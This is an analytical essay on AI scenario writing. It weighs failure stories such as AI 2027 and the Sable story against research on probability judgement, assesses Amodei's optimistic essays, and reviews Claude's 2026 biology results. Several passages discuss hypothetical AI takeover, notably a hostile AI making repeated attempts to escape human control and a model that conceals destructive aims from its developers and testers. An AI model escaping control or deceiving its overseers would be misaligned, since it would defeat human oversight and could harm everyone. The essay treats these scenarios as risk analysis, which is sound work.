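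Experts are also susceptible to this effect. In his book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested the methods of scenario consultants, who promise to reduce their clients' overconfidence by having them imagine a wider range of futures. He had political experts work through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. According to Bryan Caplan's summary for Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%.

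Tetlock explains that the experts started with the abstract idea of Canada breaking up and explored increasingly specific versions of it, with Quebec seceding, the Maritime provinces staying close to Ontario, and Alberta considering joining the United States. Each version was vivid and plausible, and the experts found it increasingly hard to keep the alternatives in mind. To bring probabilities totalling 158% back to 100%, an expert would have to divide each one by 1.58, so a 40% chance would become about 25%. This correction would be right only if the exercise had inflated every probability by the same proportion.

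The exercise also made the experts less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. The largest errors came from "foxes", Tetlock's term for open-minded thinkers who draw on many ideas, when they were forecasting in their own speciality. Foxes usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, but here hedgehogs were less affected because they tend to dismiss odd possibilities. Many people who write and discuss AI scenarios are open-minded specialists, so they may be prone to the same error.

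Tetlock tested only two topics, though, and Canada stayed together. If it had broken up, the exercise might have seemed to correct complacency. The sum of 158% is the stronger result because a total above 100% is wrong whatever happened to Canada. It also shows that reading several scenarios does not stop people from overrating each one. A minister who works through CFG's five scenarios and ten endings might think most of the endings are quite likely, and because CFG gave no probabilities, she would have no total to check.

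### The objection, premise by premise

These results support a serious objection to failure stories:

1. A failure story is a chain of uncertain steps.
2. Each added step lowers the probability that the whole story comes true.
3. If an added step supplies a plausible cause or motive, the story nevertheless feels more probable.
4. Readers transfer this feeling from the story to the danger it illustrates.
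5. Failure stories therefore make readers think disaster is more likely than it is.

Under the conjunction rule, adding a step can't make a story more probable, but the effect on readers' belief is less certain. Tversky and Kahneman used stories one sentence long. A story the length of AI 2027 gives readers many more plausible causes, but also many more chances to find a step they reject. A critic who knows about chip exports or Congress may trust the story less as it adds detail.

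Readers may also believe a particular story without becoming more convinced of the general danger. Someone could find OpenBrain's story gripping and still think that AI will probably turn out well. Carroll's students and Tetlock's experts did change their predictions after imagining events, but none of them read a finished story by somebody with a known point of view. Readers might discount such a story.

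The conclusion also assumes that readers started with about the right estimate. A person may put the chance of AI taking power near zero because she has never considered how it could happen. If the true chance is 5%, a story that moves her from 0.1% to 3% brings her closer to the truth, even if it moves her for bad reasons. If she started at 10%, the same story would probably make her estimate less accurate.

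Tversky and Kahneman also give a warning that supports writing failure stories. People who judge probabilities by constructing scenarios tend to favour an outcome that needs a sequence of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, and to underrate an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. Shell's managers made this mistake with the plan that needed three miracles.

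The objection therefore depends on whether safety or disaster requires the long chain of events. If AI stays safe only when ten things go right, each 90% likely given the others, the chance of failure is about 65%. The same arithmetic favours safety if disaster happens only when ten things go wrong. Christiano's and Karnofsky's stories describe a world where companies must get many things right under pressure. Someone who expects companies to notice and fix problems as they appear will think disaster requires many things to go wrong.

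### Can a story stand for a class of outcomes?

Writers such as Kokotajlo and Christiano can honestly reply that the details only illustrate a wider class of outcomes. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a more specific message can be more useful even though it is less likely to be true. For example, a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation may help its audience more than a forecast of 3% to 12%.

But the writer still has to say what belongs to the class, and a good way to find out is to change one detail at a time and check whether the ending still follows. In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 in February. If the theft came in May, or if a third country carried it out, OpenBrain might still feel threatened and hurry. But if OpenBrain could reliably check whether its models were misaligned, the story would have to end differently.

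If every version of a failure story requires the same step, the chance that any version comes true can be no higher than the chance of that step. For example, if every version requires an AI with lasting goals that conflict with its developers' aims, and the chance of such an AI is 20%, the versions together cannot be more than 20% likely, however many a writer invents. Critics can therefore weaken the case much more by showing that a shared step is unlikely than by showing that one date is wrong. Barak challenges a shared step with his argument for bounded misalignment.

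### When the ending doesn't depend on the path

Yudkowsky and Soares make the stronger claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the ending is much easier to predict than the path to it. They offer their story about Sable, an AI that escapes and makes Earth uninhabitable for humans, as one possible path.

A person can know how something will end without knowing the steps that lead there. When a beginner plays chess against a grandmaster, almost everyone can predict the winner, even though nobody can predict the moves. The grandmaster is far stronger and tries to win throughout the game, so if the beginner blocks one of her plans, she finds another. In such a game, multiplying the probabilities of the individual moves would give a tiny number that has nothing to do with who wins.

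Whether an AI takeover is like this depends partly on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose a hostile AI has a 10% chance of success each time it tries to escape control. Humans would stop all twenty of twenty independent attempts with probability 0.9²⁰, the same as the probability of the twenty-step story, so the AI would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If half of the failed attempts led people to shut the AI down for good, its chance of ever succeeding would fall to about 18%, even with unlimited attempts. This is 0.10 / (1 − 0.45), where 0.45 is the probability that an attempt fails but the AI can try again.

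So the ending is nearly independent of the path only if the AI keeps the same aim, has many routes to it, can try again after failing, and has a large advantage before the contest begins. A grandmaster already has her skill when the game starts, but an AI company builds its system's abilities over months or years. While those abilities are still modest, the path matters a lot, because an early failure could alert people in time to act.

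Barak objects on similar grounds to the sudden jump in ability in the Sable story. He expects people to see some warning signs on a more gradual path like the one in AI 2027. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that companies may explain the signs away, as people do in Karnofsky's story, but that answer is also a claim about how events would unfold.

The title of their book also includes an "if". If there is a 30% chance that anyone builds an AI with hostile goals and a decisive advantage, and such an AI would win 90% of the time, the chance that one is built and wins is only 27%. The 30% depends on what companies and governments do beforehand, though the 90% may not depend on how the AI came to be built.

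### Putting probabilities beside the text

A writer can also state how likely each part is. Since percentages are awkward in the story itself, the AI Futures Project recommends putting such information in footnotes, expandable boxes and supplements, as it did with AI 2027.

Experiments suggest that such numbers can help readers if they are counts instead of percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were also over 55. The second group cannot be larger than the first, yet 65% of the students gave it the higher figure. When the researchers asked other students how many men in a sample of 100 fit each description, 25% made the error. The error rate fell to 11% among students who first estimated how many of the 100 men were over 55.

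The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many supposed biases, including this one, can disappear when problems use frequencies instead of probabilities, as Collins explains in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. In the health survey, the error became much rarer but did not disappear. It was also harder to fix in the Linda problem, where arguments and bets did little to help. Still, writers of failure stories could easily use frequencies. A writer might ask readers to picture 100 possible futures and state that a company loses control of its AI in eight of them. A race with a rival is the main reason in three of the eight, and a stolen model starts the race in one of the three. The numbers are invented, but readers can easily see that each added cause leaves fewer futures.

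The AI Futures Project notes that writers may overestimate the probability of a scenario they have described in painstaking detail, because they can picture it more easily than scenarios nobody has written. One remedy is to write down a probability before starting the story and explain any later change. Another is to estimate the alternatives as well, including the good and the boring ones, and check that the probabilities add up to 100%, which those given by Tetlock's experts did not.

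### Amodei's case without a story

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on the risks of powerful AI, Dario Amodei argues that to take the risk seriously, "we don't need a specific narrow story for how it happens." He argues that AI models already develop many strange and unwanted behaviours, for many reasons, and that some of these will be coherent and persistent, and some of those will be destructive. As models become more capable, the harm could grow from individuals to humanity as a whole.

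Small fractions can still matter if there are enough cases. If models developed 1,000 kinds of unwanted behaviour over the years, 5% of them were coherent and persistent, and 5% of those were destructive, there would be two or three dangerous kinds. Amodei gives no such figures, and nobody knows the right ones. The argument has the same form as the calculation with five routes, and it still holds if one of the routes turns out to be impossible.

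Amodei is just as critical of people who consider disaster inevitable. They usually argue that training an AI on many different tasks will teach it to seek power, because power helps with nearly all of them. He calls this argument vague and says it relies on hidden assumptions, above all that a model pursues one narrow goal with complete consistency. In his experience, models are psychologically more complicated than that, and their behaviour is hard to predict from first principles. He says people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often "clean-sounding stories" turn out to be wrong.

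Yet he gives several very short stories right after rejecting the need for a narrow one. An AI might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide to exterminate humanity because humans eat animals. It might conclude that it is in a video game whose goal is to defeat all other players. Or it might develop a personality that would count as paranoid or violent in a human. Without these examples, readers would struggle to judge what "weird and unpredictable" behaviour includes or why testing might miss it.

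The routes are also less independent than they appear in the list. In each one, a model consistently behaves destructively, the developers fail to notice in time, and the model is powerful enough to do great harm. Better methods for seeing what a model is about to do could block several routes at once, and a company that cut its tests short would make all of them more likely. Someone who knows only that there are many routes cannot estimate how far the danger would fall if developers improved their tests. They would have to follow at least a few of the routes step by step, which means writing some narrow stories.

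## What "Machines of Loving Grace" describes and why it was written

*Machines of Loving Grace*, which Amodei published in October 2024, describes what the world might look like if everything goes right with AI. He called his predictions guesses and expected to get plenty of them wrong, but he included many details because he thinks a concrete vision helps discussion more than a cautious, abstract one. The essay explains why this good world might be possible, but it has no plot and says little about how companies and governments would get there safely. Amodei's essay on the dangers of AI followed fifteen months later.

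### A country of geniuses

Amodei writes about "powerful AI" rather than AGI, a term he finds imprecise and overhyped. He means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, programming and writing. It can do anything a person can do from a computer, such as sending messages, ordering materials or directing an experiment. It works alone for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when needed. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment. Its owners can run millions of copies of it at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

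Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer, and he set the question of timing aside. His predictions cover the 5 to 10 years after it arrives, so readers can check them against calendar dates only after agreeing that a particular system meets his definition of powerful AI.

### What limits intelligence

Amodei takes a position between two extreme views of what such a system would do. One is that it would transform the world within days, and the other is that it would add very little because data and social obstacles already set the pace of progress. His reasoning borrows an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and likewise a research project that is waiting for cells to grow may gain little from more intelligence. For each task, he asks how much more intelligence would help, how soon, and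 what else the task needs.

He lists five things that can hold intelligence back:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
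- People impose constraints through laws, habits and institutions. An aligned AI would respect them.
- Physical laws set limits that no amount of intelligence can remove.

Amodei expects these limits to be tight at first and to loosen as AI finds ways around some of them, for example by replacing animal experiments with better tests on cells. This makes his view more moderate than that of AI 2027. He thinks AI will probably help build better AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because the other limits will soon hold progress back. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because AI 2027 is mostly about AI research, which happens largely on computers, while the limits Amodei describes are tightest in laboratories and hospitals.

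### The compressed 21st century

Many biologists doubt that AI can do much for their field, because it can analyse data but can't fix bad data. Amodei answers that they are thinking of AI as a tool for analysis. He means a "virtual biologist" that also designs experiments, invents new methods and tells robots or people what to do in the lab.

His estimate of how much faster biology would go has four steps:

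1. About one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are ways of measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR.
2. With many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often.
3. Most other progress in biology and medicine follows from them.
4. Powerful AI could therefore deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

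He calls the result the "compressed 21st century". He supports the second step by pointing out that a few people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects are often small and neglected, so money is not the main constraint. Most projects don't depend on each other, so many could run at once.

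The CRISPR example is weaker evidence than it seems because Amodei chose it knowing how it turned out. Biologists have studied many other oddities for decades without getting a useful tool from them, and an AI would have to spend laboratory time on those too. The third step also matters a great deal. If major discoveries account for half of progress and the other half continues at its old rate, then making those discoveries ten times as often speeds up biology by a factor of only 5.5. Biology would then make 55 years of progress in ten years, and fewer than 28 in five.

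Amodei doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years in ten, which is the same average rate. These views are consistent because he expects a fixed delay from experiments that have to run one after another, however clever the researchers are. A great many projects can go through that delay at the same time.

He also expects clinical trials to get faster. He says most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any effect. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months because they worked so well. He thinks a delay of about a year per drug would still allow a transformation.

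From this he predicts, among other things, that medicine will prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, prevent Alzheimer's, cure most genetic disease, cut cancer deaths and cases by 95% or more, and double the human lifespan to 150. He says he used no rigorous method to make the list. Two of the predictions depend on past trends that don't quite support them. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year. At that rate, they would fall by about 87% in a century (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) and take almost 150 years to fall by 95%. Life expectancy did nearly double in the 20th century, but mostly because fewer children died, and Amodei acknowledges that slowing ageing is a different task. He adds in a footnote that even if researchers managed it within the 5 to 10 years, they might not know by then that they had succeeded.

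### The other four areas

Amodei applies the same reasoning and speed-up to neuroscience. He expects most mental illness, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction, to be cured or prevented through new drugs, better tools for measuring and altering neurons, ideas from AI research and improved therapy. He is less sure about conditions such as psychopathy that may come from the structure of the brain. He once built probes to study neurons, but says he is not an expert in psychiatry.

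Amodei is less confident about poverty because economies are complex and depend on what people are willing to do, and because corruption and weak institutions could waste good advice. He guesses that about half of the health benefits could reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. His "dream scenario" for developing economies is growth of 20% a year, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, income would rise from his starting figure of $2,000 to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so it would come close to China's level of roughly $13,000 only at the end of that period.

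On peace and government, Amodei sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy. It can help both sides of a conflict and makes propaganda and surveillance easier. He therefore proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies secures its supply of chips, develops AI quickly and keeps key resources from its adversaries. The coalition would gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that support it, until its opponents found it better to join than to compete. He also hopes AI could make courts more impartial and help citizens get the public services they are entitled to. He calls these ideas somewhat vague and possibly "unrealistically utopian".

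Amodei has the fewest answers about work. He doesn't think people need to be the best at something to find it meaningful, and he enjoys video games and swimming although others are better at them. Earning a living worries him more. While AI can do only 90% of a job, people can become more productive by doing the other 10%, but he expects AI eventually to become so good and cheap that this no longer works. A universal basic income might be part of the solution, or AI systems might distribute resources to humans by a rule nobody has worked out yet. He becomes less confident with each area the essay covers, as the results depend more on what people agree to do and less on what researchers can discover.

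### Why he had said so little about benefits

Amodei gives four reasons why he and Anthropic had mostly talked about risks. The first, which he calls leverage, is that talking about risks can change more. The second is that an AI company praising AI can look like it is spreading propaganda or distracting people from the dangers. He also thinks it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", an investors' phrase for promoting what you own. Third, he dislikes the grandiosity of AI leaders who talk as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation. Fourth, he thinks that talk of uploaded minds and space exploration makes ordinary readers take the subject less seriously and brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable.

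Amodei wrote the essay anyway because he thinks fear is not enough to motivate people. He argues that they need a plan that goes beyond handling emergencies, and that a future in which everyone is better off might persuade them to put aside their quarrels. He gives no evidence that a hopeful essay has this effect. He suggests that experts in biology, economics and international relations should write a better version together, with his as a starting prompt.

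### Alignment, sales and one side's victory

Amodei openly assumes that developers have solved alignment. He writes that with an unaligned AI "we're back to talking about risks", so his predictions apply only if that assumption holds. Someone who worries about misalignment could complain that he assumes away the hardest problem, and readers who forget this condition will be too hopeful.

The speed of progress is also hard to separate from the safety problem. The millions of copies find cures quickly because they can order materials and run laboratories with little supervision, and a misaligned system could use the same access to make a virus, as Sable does. If developers withhold that access until they trust the system, progress may take longer than the 5 to 10 years. Anthropic already faces this choice. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*,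 the company blocked protein design and other sensitive biology tasks on its most capable model, Claude Fable 5, because the same abilities could help someone build a biological weapon.

Another complaint is that Amodei is selling something. e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei's Vision*, an early blog post by a lawyer, instead praised him as an experienced scientist and "not a salesman like Sam Altman". But Anthropic has since acquired a larger stake in his predictions about biology. R&D World reported that the company paid roughly $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, a start-up with eight employees, and announced its own drug discovery programme. The programme is for neglected diseases that drug companies tend to avoid, so it may not be very profitable. According to Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, Amodei himself wrote in 2026 that most people find the promise to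 cure cancer deceptive, and that AI companies had not yet kept their big promises. His financial interest is a reason to check his arguments carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong.

A more serious objection to the entente strategy is that a government that hears its rivals are seeking military superiority over it has a strong reason to race, steal models or sabotage data centres. In Barak's "hot mess" scenario, catastrophe comes when one country believes it has a large but temporary advantage, and Amodei recommends that democracies seek an advantage even if it is only temporary. He could reply that a world in which authoritarian states lead in AI would be worse, and that his coalition offers its opponents a share of the benefits. But those opponents would have to trust the coalition to keep its promise once it could no longer lose. The strategy also requires developing AI quickly, which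 leaves less time to solve the alignment problem that every other prediction in the essay depends on. And it relies on the democracies remaining democratic when their governments control the most powerful AI.

### Slow cells and slow trials

Biologists have disputed the speed of the compressed century more than its direction. McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, calls the vision inspiring but thinks Amodei mostly passes over the tools that laboratories would need first. Almost every experiment in molecular biology involves copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, which can take a week. Human cells divide about once a day. Nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene will work in the bacterium *E. coli*, the most studied microbe. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 per letter in 2000 to about $0.10, but stopped falling around 2020.

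McCarty also quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose lab took six months to discover that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining a project. A smarter researcher might have suspected the gasket sooner, but only if someone or something in the room could detect the residue. Amodei lists most of the same obstacles, so the two mainly disagree about what has to come first. Amodei expects AI to work around slow experiments and poor data, while McCarty thinks scientists need faster experiments and better data before they can build AI that understands cells.

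In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei speculated that clinical trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Researchers can test osteoporosis drugs on a kind of rat whose response predicts the human one unusually well, and about 84% of final-stage trials for the disease succeed, against an average of 58% across all diseases. Yet these trials still need 10,000 to 16,000 people and three to five years, because fractures are rare and researchers must wait for enough of them. Each trial costs $500 million to $1 billion, and only two drugs remain in late-stage development.

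Teslo's example shows that confidence in a drug doesn't shorten its trial. But Amodei's argument was about drugs with larger effects, and he has a point about those. Suppose 1,000 untreated people have 20 fractures in a year. If 1,000 people who take a new drug have 14, the difference could easily be luck. If they have none, the difference is almost certainly not luck, and the researchers don't need 10,000 people or a second year. Such a trial could still miss a side effect that takes five years to appear, and a new drug usually has to beat an existing treatment, which is harder than beating no treatment.

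Trials could also finish sooner if regulators accepted an early sign of benefit, such as denser bones, instead of requiring evidence of fewer fractures. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get bone density accepted, which is longer than Amodei's compressed century. It took that long because companies kept their data apart, nobody had much reason to pay for the work, and the approval process was long and unclear, not because of the science. Amodei himself counts human institutions among the things that intelligence cannot easily speed up. A reader who replied to Teslo at Asimov Press thought that the faults of today's trials matter little in a world that makes a century of progress in a decade. That may be true of the technology, but someone still has to change the rules.

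### The evidence of 2026

By autumn 2026, AI systems were doing useful work in biology, mostly in the early stages of research. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had designed small proteins that attach to a chosen target, a common first step towards a drug. The designs worked for 14 of 15 targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026). Two outside laboratories tested the proteins, which makes the result more credible, although no independent scientists had reviewed it. In a separate chemistry task, Claude wrote a report in under 25 minutes, while the laboratory's own report arrived four days after the first measurement. This comparison exaggerates Claude's speed advantage, because a chemist needs only 30 to 60 minutes of work per sample and presumably spends most of the four days on other things.

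Claude was less dependable on hard problems. In Anthropic's test of biological data analysis, many of its correct answers to questions that human experts couldn't solve were on questions it got right only once or twice in five attempts, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Releases BioMysteryBench To Evaluate AI Capabilities In Bioinformatics Research*. A scientist who doesn't know the answer can't easily tell which attempts are correct.

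The result closest to Amodei's argument came on 23 September. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) links to the biology section of his essay and describes work by a research group that Anthropic set up to see whether AI could speed up discoveries like CRISPR. The scientists asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 AI agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and narrowed some 3,500 candidates to 20. One agent noticed that an enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria sat next to a long series of repeated DNA sequences, a pattern that resembles CRISPR. Scientists already knew of the enzyme, and Anthropic claimed to have discovered only the arrangement around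 it, which it named ART.

Amodei wrote on X that ART might be a new way to edit genes. The evidence doesn't show this, since Anthropic has not found out what ART does. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing", and Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results interesting but preliminary.

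Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. He had found the enzymes in 2022 and was a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that included them. His group had not published its work, but it had used Claude to write code and edit manuscripts, and he had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the system. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists could not read them, and that it knew of no earlier publication. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, gives both accounts.

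Mestre has a strong claim to have found the system first. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said he and others had been discussing it with Mestre for years, and the New York Times reviewed messages and figures that document the research. It is much less clear whether Claude learned of the system from him. Mestre found the resemblance striking but said "coincidences happen", and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that Anthropic used his work. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues present session records in which Claude finds the repeats by reading the DNA itself, and they identify signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is some evidence that Claude noticed the pattern for itself, but earlier training may still have made it more likely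 to think the pattern important.

If Claude did find the system independently, it made a real discovery, but somebody else had made it first. The agents' speed would still support part of Amodei's case. Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks to months for such a search. If that means two weeks to three months, the agents were about 16 to 100 times as fast. As recently as February, in Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026), Anthropic's Jonah Cool had described AI agents as taking over slow tasks so that humans could make the discoveries.

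But noticing odd repeats was also the quick part of developing CRISPR. By Amodei's account, 25 years passed before anyone saw how to edit genes with them, a delay he blames on a shortage of ingenuity. ART is now at about the stage CRISPR had reached in the 1980s. If AI helps turn it into a working tool within two or three years, that will be much better evidence for his view than the search was. If ART turns out to do nothing useful, it will be one of many odd findings that never led to a tool.

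Mestre had said that Claude completely changed how he did science, but because of the dispute he is now moving his projects to other companies' models. Amodei's list of human constraints would lead us to expect this effect. If other scientists also become afraid to share unpublished work with AI, biology will speed up less than the models' abilities would allow.

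## How failure stories and optimistic visions differ as guides to action

Even if Amodei is right about how quickly AI could cure diseases, a government still has to decide which dangers to deal with first and how much delay to accept. A description of the cures is mainly useful for judging what people would lose from a delay, while a failure story is mainly useful for weighing the dangers.

### Starting points and destinations

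A failure story explains each step from the present to a disaster, while "Machines of Loving Grace" begins after developers have solved alignment. A prescriptive scenario also starts in the present, but it ends well and describes the steps its authors recommend. The table's example is AI 2040, the AI Futures Project's plan for delaying superintelligence.

| | Failure story (AI 2027) | Optimistic vision ("Machines of Loving Grace") | Prescriptive scenario (AI 2040) |
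|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption at the start | People respond to ordinary pressures, such as a race with China | Developers have solved alignment | The US government acts wisely |
| What it explains | The path | Mostly the destination | Both |
| What would count against it | A step that every version needs turns out to be unlikely | Science stays slow after powerful AI arrives | The steps would not work, or a rival plan would do better |
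| Decision it can inform | What to test for, monitor or forbid | Which benefits to pursue, and how much they are worth | What to do first, and what must be ready by when |

All three are hard to refute. A disaster would not show that Amodei was wrong about biology, because he was describing a world that had avoided disaster. AI 2040 would not be discredited if governments ignored it, since advice can be good even if nobody takes it. Its critics have to argue that the advice would have failed even if governments had followed it, or that no government could have followed it.

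### One unhandled danger can be enough

AI turns out well only if people handle every danger serious enough to ruin the outcome. Suppose there are three such dangers, and people have independent chances of 90%, 90% and 50% of handling them. The chance of handling all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 41%. Raising the 50% to 60% would bring the total to about 49%, while raising one of the 90% chances to 100% would bring it only to 45%. If both improvements took the same effort, people should start with the danger they are least likely to handle. To find it, they have to study how they could fail to handle each one, which a picture of the world after they have handled all three doesn't show.

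Most benefits of AI would be valuable even if others never arrived. If AI cured cancer but not Alzheimer's disease, the cure would help cancer patients just as much. Amodei can therefore be wrong about half of his predictions and still describe a desirable future, whereas a safety plan that deals with only half of the fatal dangers may be of little use.

Society could recover from the limited terrorist attack in Barak's "hot mess" if governments reacted sensibly. The more easily people can recover from problems, the more reasonable it is to deal with them as they appear.

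Barak's warning that a remedy for one danger can worsen another also applies here, and Amodei gives more examples at the end of "The Adolescence of Technology." Building AI carefully takes time, which could let authoritarian states get ahead. Democracies need powerful AI to resist those states, but their own governments could use it against their citizens. A government that overreacts to AI-assisted terrorism could create a surveillance state. A planner therefore can't simply maximize each of the three chances.

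Delaying AI can also do harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay on slowing AI down, Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. Suppose a year's delay in AI leads to 10 million deaths because cures arrive later, and a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. The delay then saves lives on average if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than 10 million / 8 billion, or 0.125 percentage points. This calculation leaves out future generations and any new dangers that the delay creates. It also requires someone to have thought about both the benefits of AI, to estimate the deaths from delay, and how AI fails, to estimate how much delay reduces the risk.

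### The leverage argument

Amodei's first reason for talking mostly about risks was that this gave him more leverage. His argument has three parts:

1. Market forces will deliver AI and many of its benefits whatever anyone says about them.
2. The risks are not predetermined, and people's actions can greatly change their likelihood.
3. Attention to risks therefore changes the future more than attention to benefits does.

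Markets neglect some benefits, however. A company earns little by curing a disease that mainly affects poor people, and the law can forbid products that people want. Amodei lists nuclear power, supersonic flight and elevators as advances held back by regulation or misplaced fear. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process, and that AI will overload the system unless governments reform it. He wanted stricter rules for AI itself, but for the technologies that AI speeds up, he worried more that regulators would slow progress than that they would miss a danger.

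He can reply that he only ever claimed "many (not all)" of the benefits for the market. That saves the first premise but narrows the conclusion, as an example with invented numbers shows:

- A benefit worth 100 units is already 95% likely, and a campaign could make it 96% likely. The campaign is worth 1 unit.
- A danger that would cost 100 units is 20% likely, and a campaign could cut this to 15%. The campaign is worth 5 units.
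- A cure for a neglected disease is worth 30 units and is 20% likely, and a campaign could make it 50% likely. The campaign is worth 9 units.

The argument therefore supports working on things that others neglect and that effort can change. These will often be risks, but someone who knows how to speed up drug approvals may do more good by doing so.

Yudkowsky and Soares would challenge the second premise. If almost any superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone, building it carefully changes very little, and the only action that would help much is to stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without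 arguing for it. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But success with them is weak evidence about systems that could outwit the people who test them.

People who trust markets more also object that if risks respond to what people do, they should respond to commercial pressure too. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, points out that Anthropic's safety work also made its models more reliable, which businesses value. Amodei describes a similar pressure in hiring. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top".

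But customers reward the kinds of safety they can notice. A bank will pay more for a model that doesn't invent figures. It has less reason to pay for one that won't attack a stranger's servers, and it can't reward a company for removing a danger that nobody has detected. Amodei accepts that competition also drives companies to cut corners, and he wants laws as well as good examples. The leverage argument is therefore strongest for dangers that would hurt outsiders or appear late, which include most of the disasters in failure stories.

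The conclusion also holds only if attention to risks leads to useful action. Amodei thinks that some of the least sensible people who warned about AI in 2023 and 2024 became the most prominent, and that their sensational language and extreme demands made a backlash inevitable. Mowshowitz blames the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by people with power and money at stake. If Amodei is right, some warnings about risk were counterproductive. Even if he is wrong, the argument supports work on risks in general, which an engineer can do by improving a safety test instead of writing a story.

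### Amodei's five categories of risk

Amodei organised "The Adolescence of Technology" by type of danger, without a plot. He asks readers to imagine that they are the national security adviser of a major state in about 2027, when a country of 50 million geniuses suddenly appears. He would worry about five things:

- The country might have hostile aims of its own.
- Terrorists might hire its geniuses to cause destruction.
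- A dictator or a rogue company might control it and use it to seize power.
- It might cause mass unemployment or extreme inequality merely by taking part in the economy.
- Very fast change might destabilise society in ways nobody has foreseen.

Amodei's argument about terrorism shows how well this method can work. Someone able to make a biological weapon today probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, so the people able to kill millions rarely want to. AI could change this by guiding an angry but otherwise average person through each step. Although the argument describes no particular terrorist, companies can draw a clear task from it, which is to stop their models from giving this help even to people who work hard to trick them. Amodei thinks this will take more defences than ordinary training provides.

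The categories are less useful for deciding what to do first. Amodei notes near the end that job losses might force governments to deal with the other dangers while the public is angry. In Barak's "hot mess", that anger comes at the start and leads to a shortage of computing power, so a reader can see why a government might want to address unemployment early.

Amodei's requests in January were modest. He wanted writers to avoid "doomerism", meaning treating disaster as inevitable and, more broadly, thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He wanted companies to publish their safety practices and test results, and governments to pass limited rules, such as California's transparency law, SB 53, while they learned whether stronger ones were necessary. He called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would continue. He thought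 democracies could instead deny those countries advanced chips and use the lead of a few years to build more carefully.

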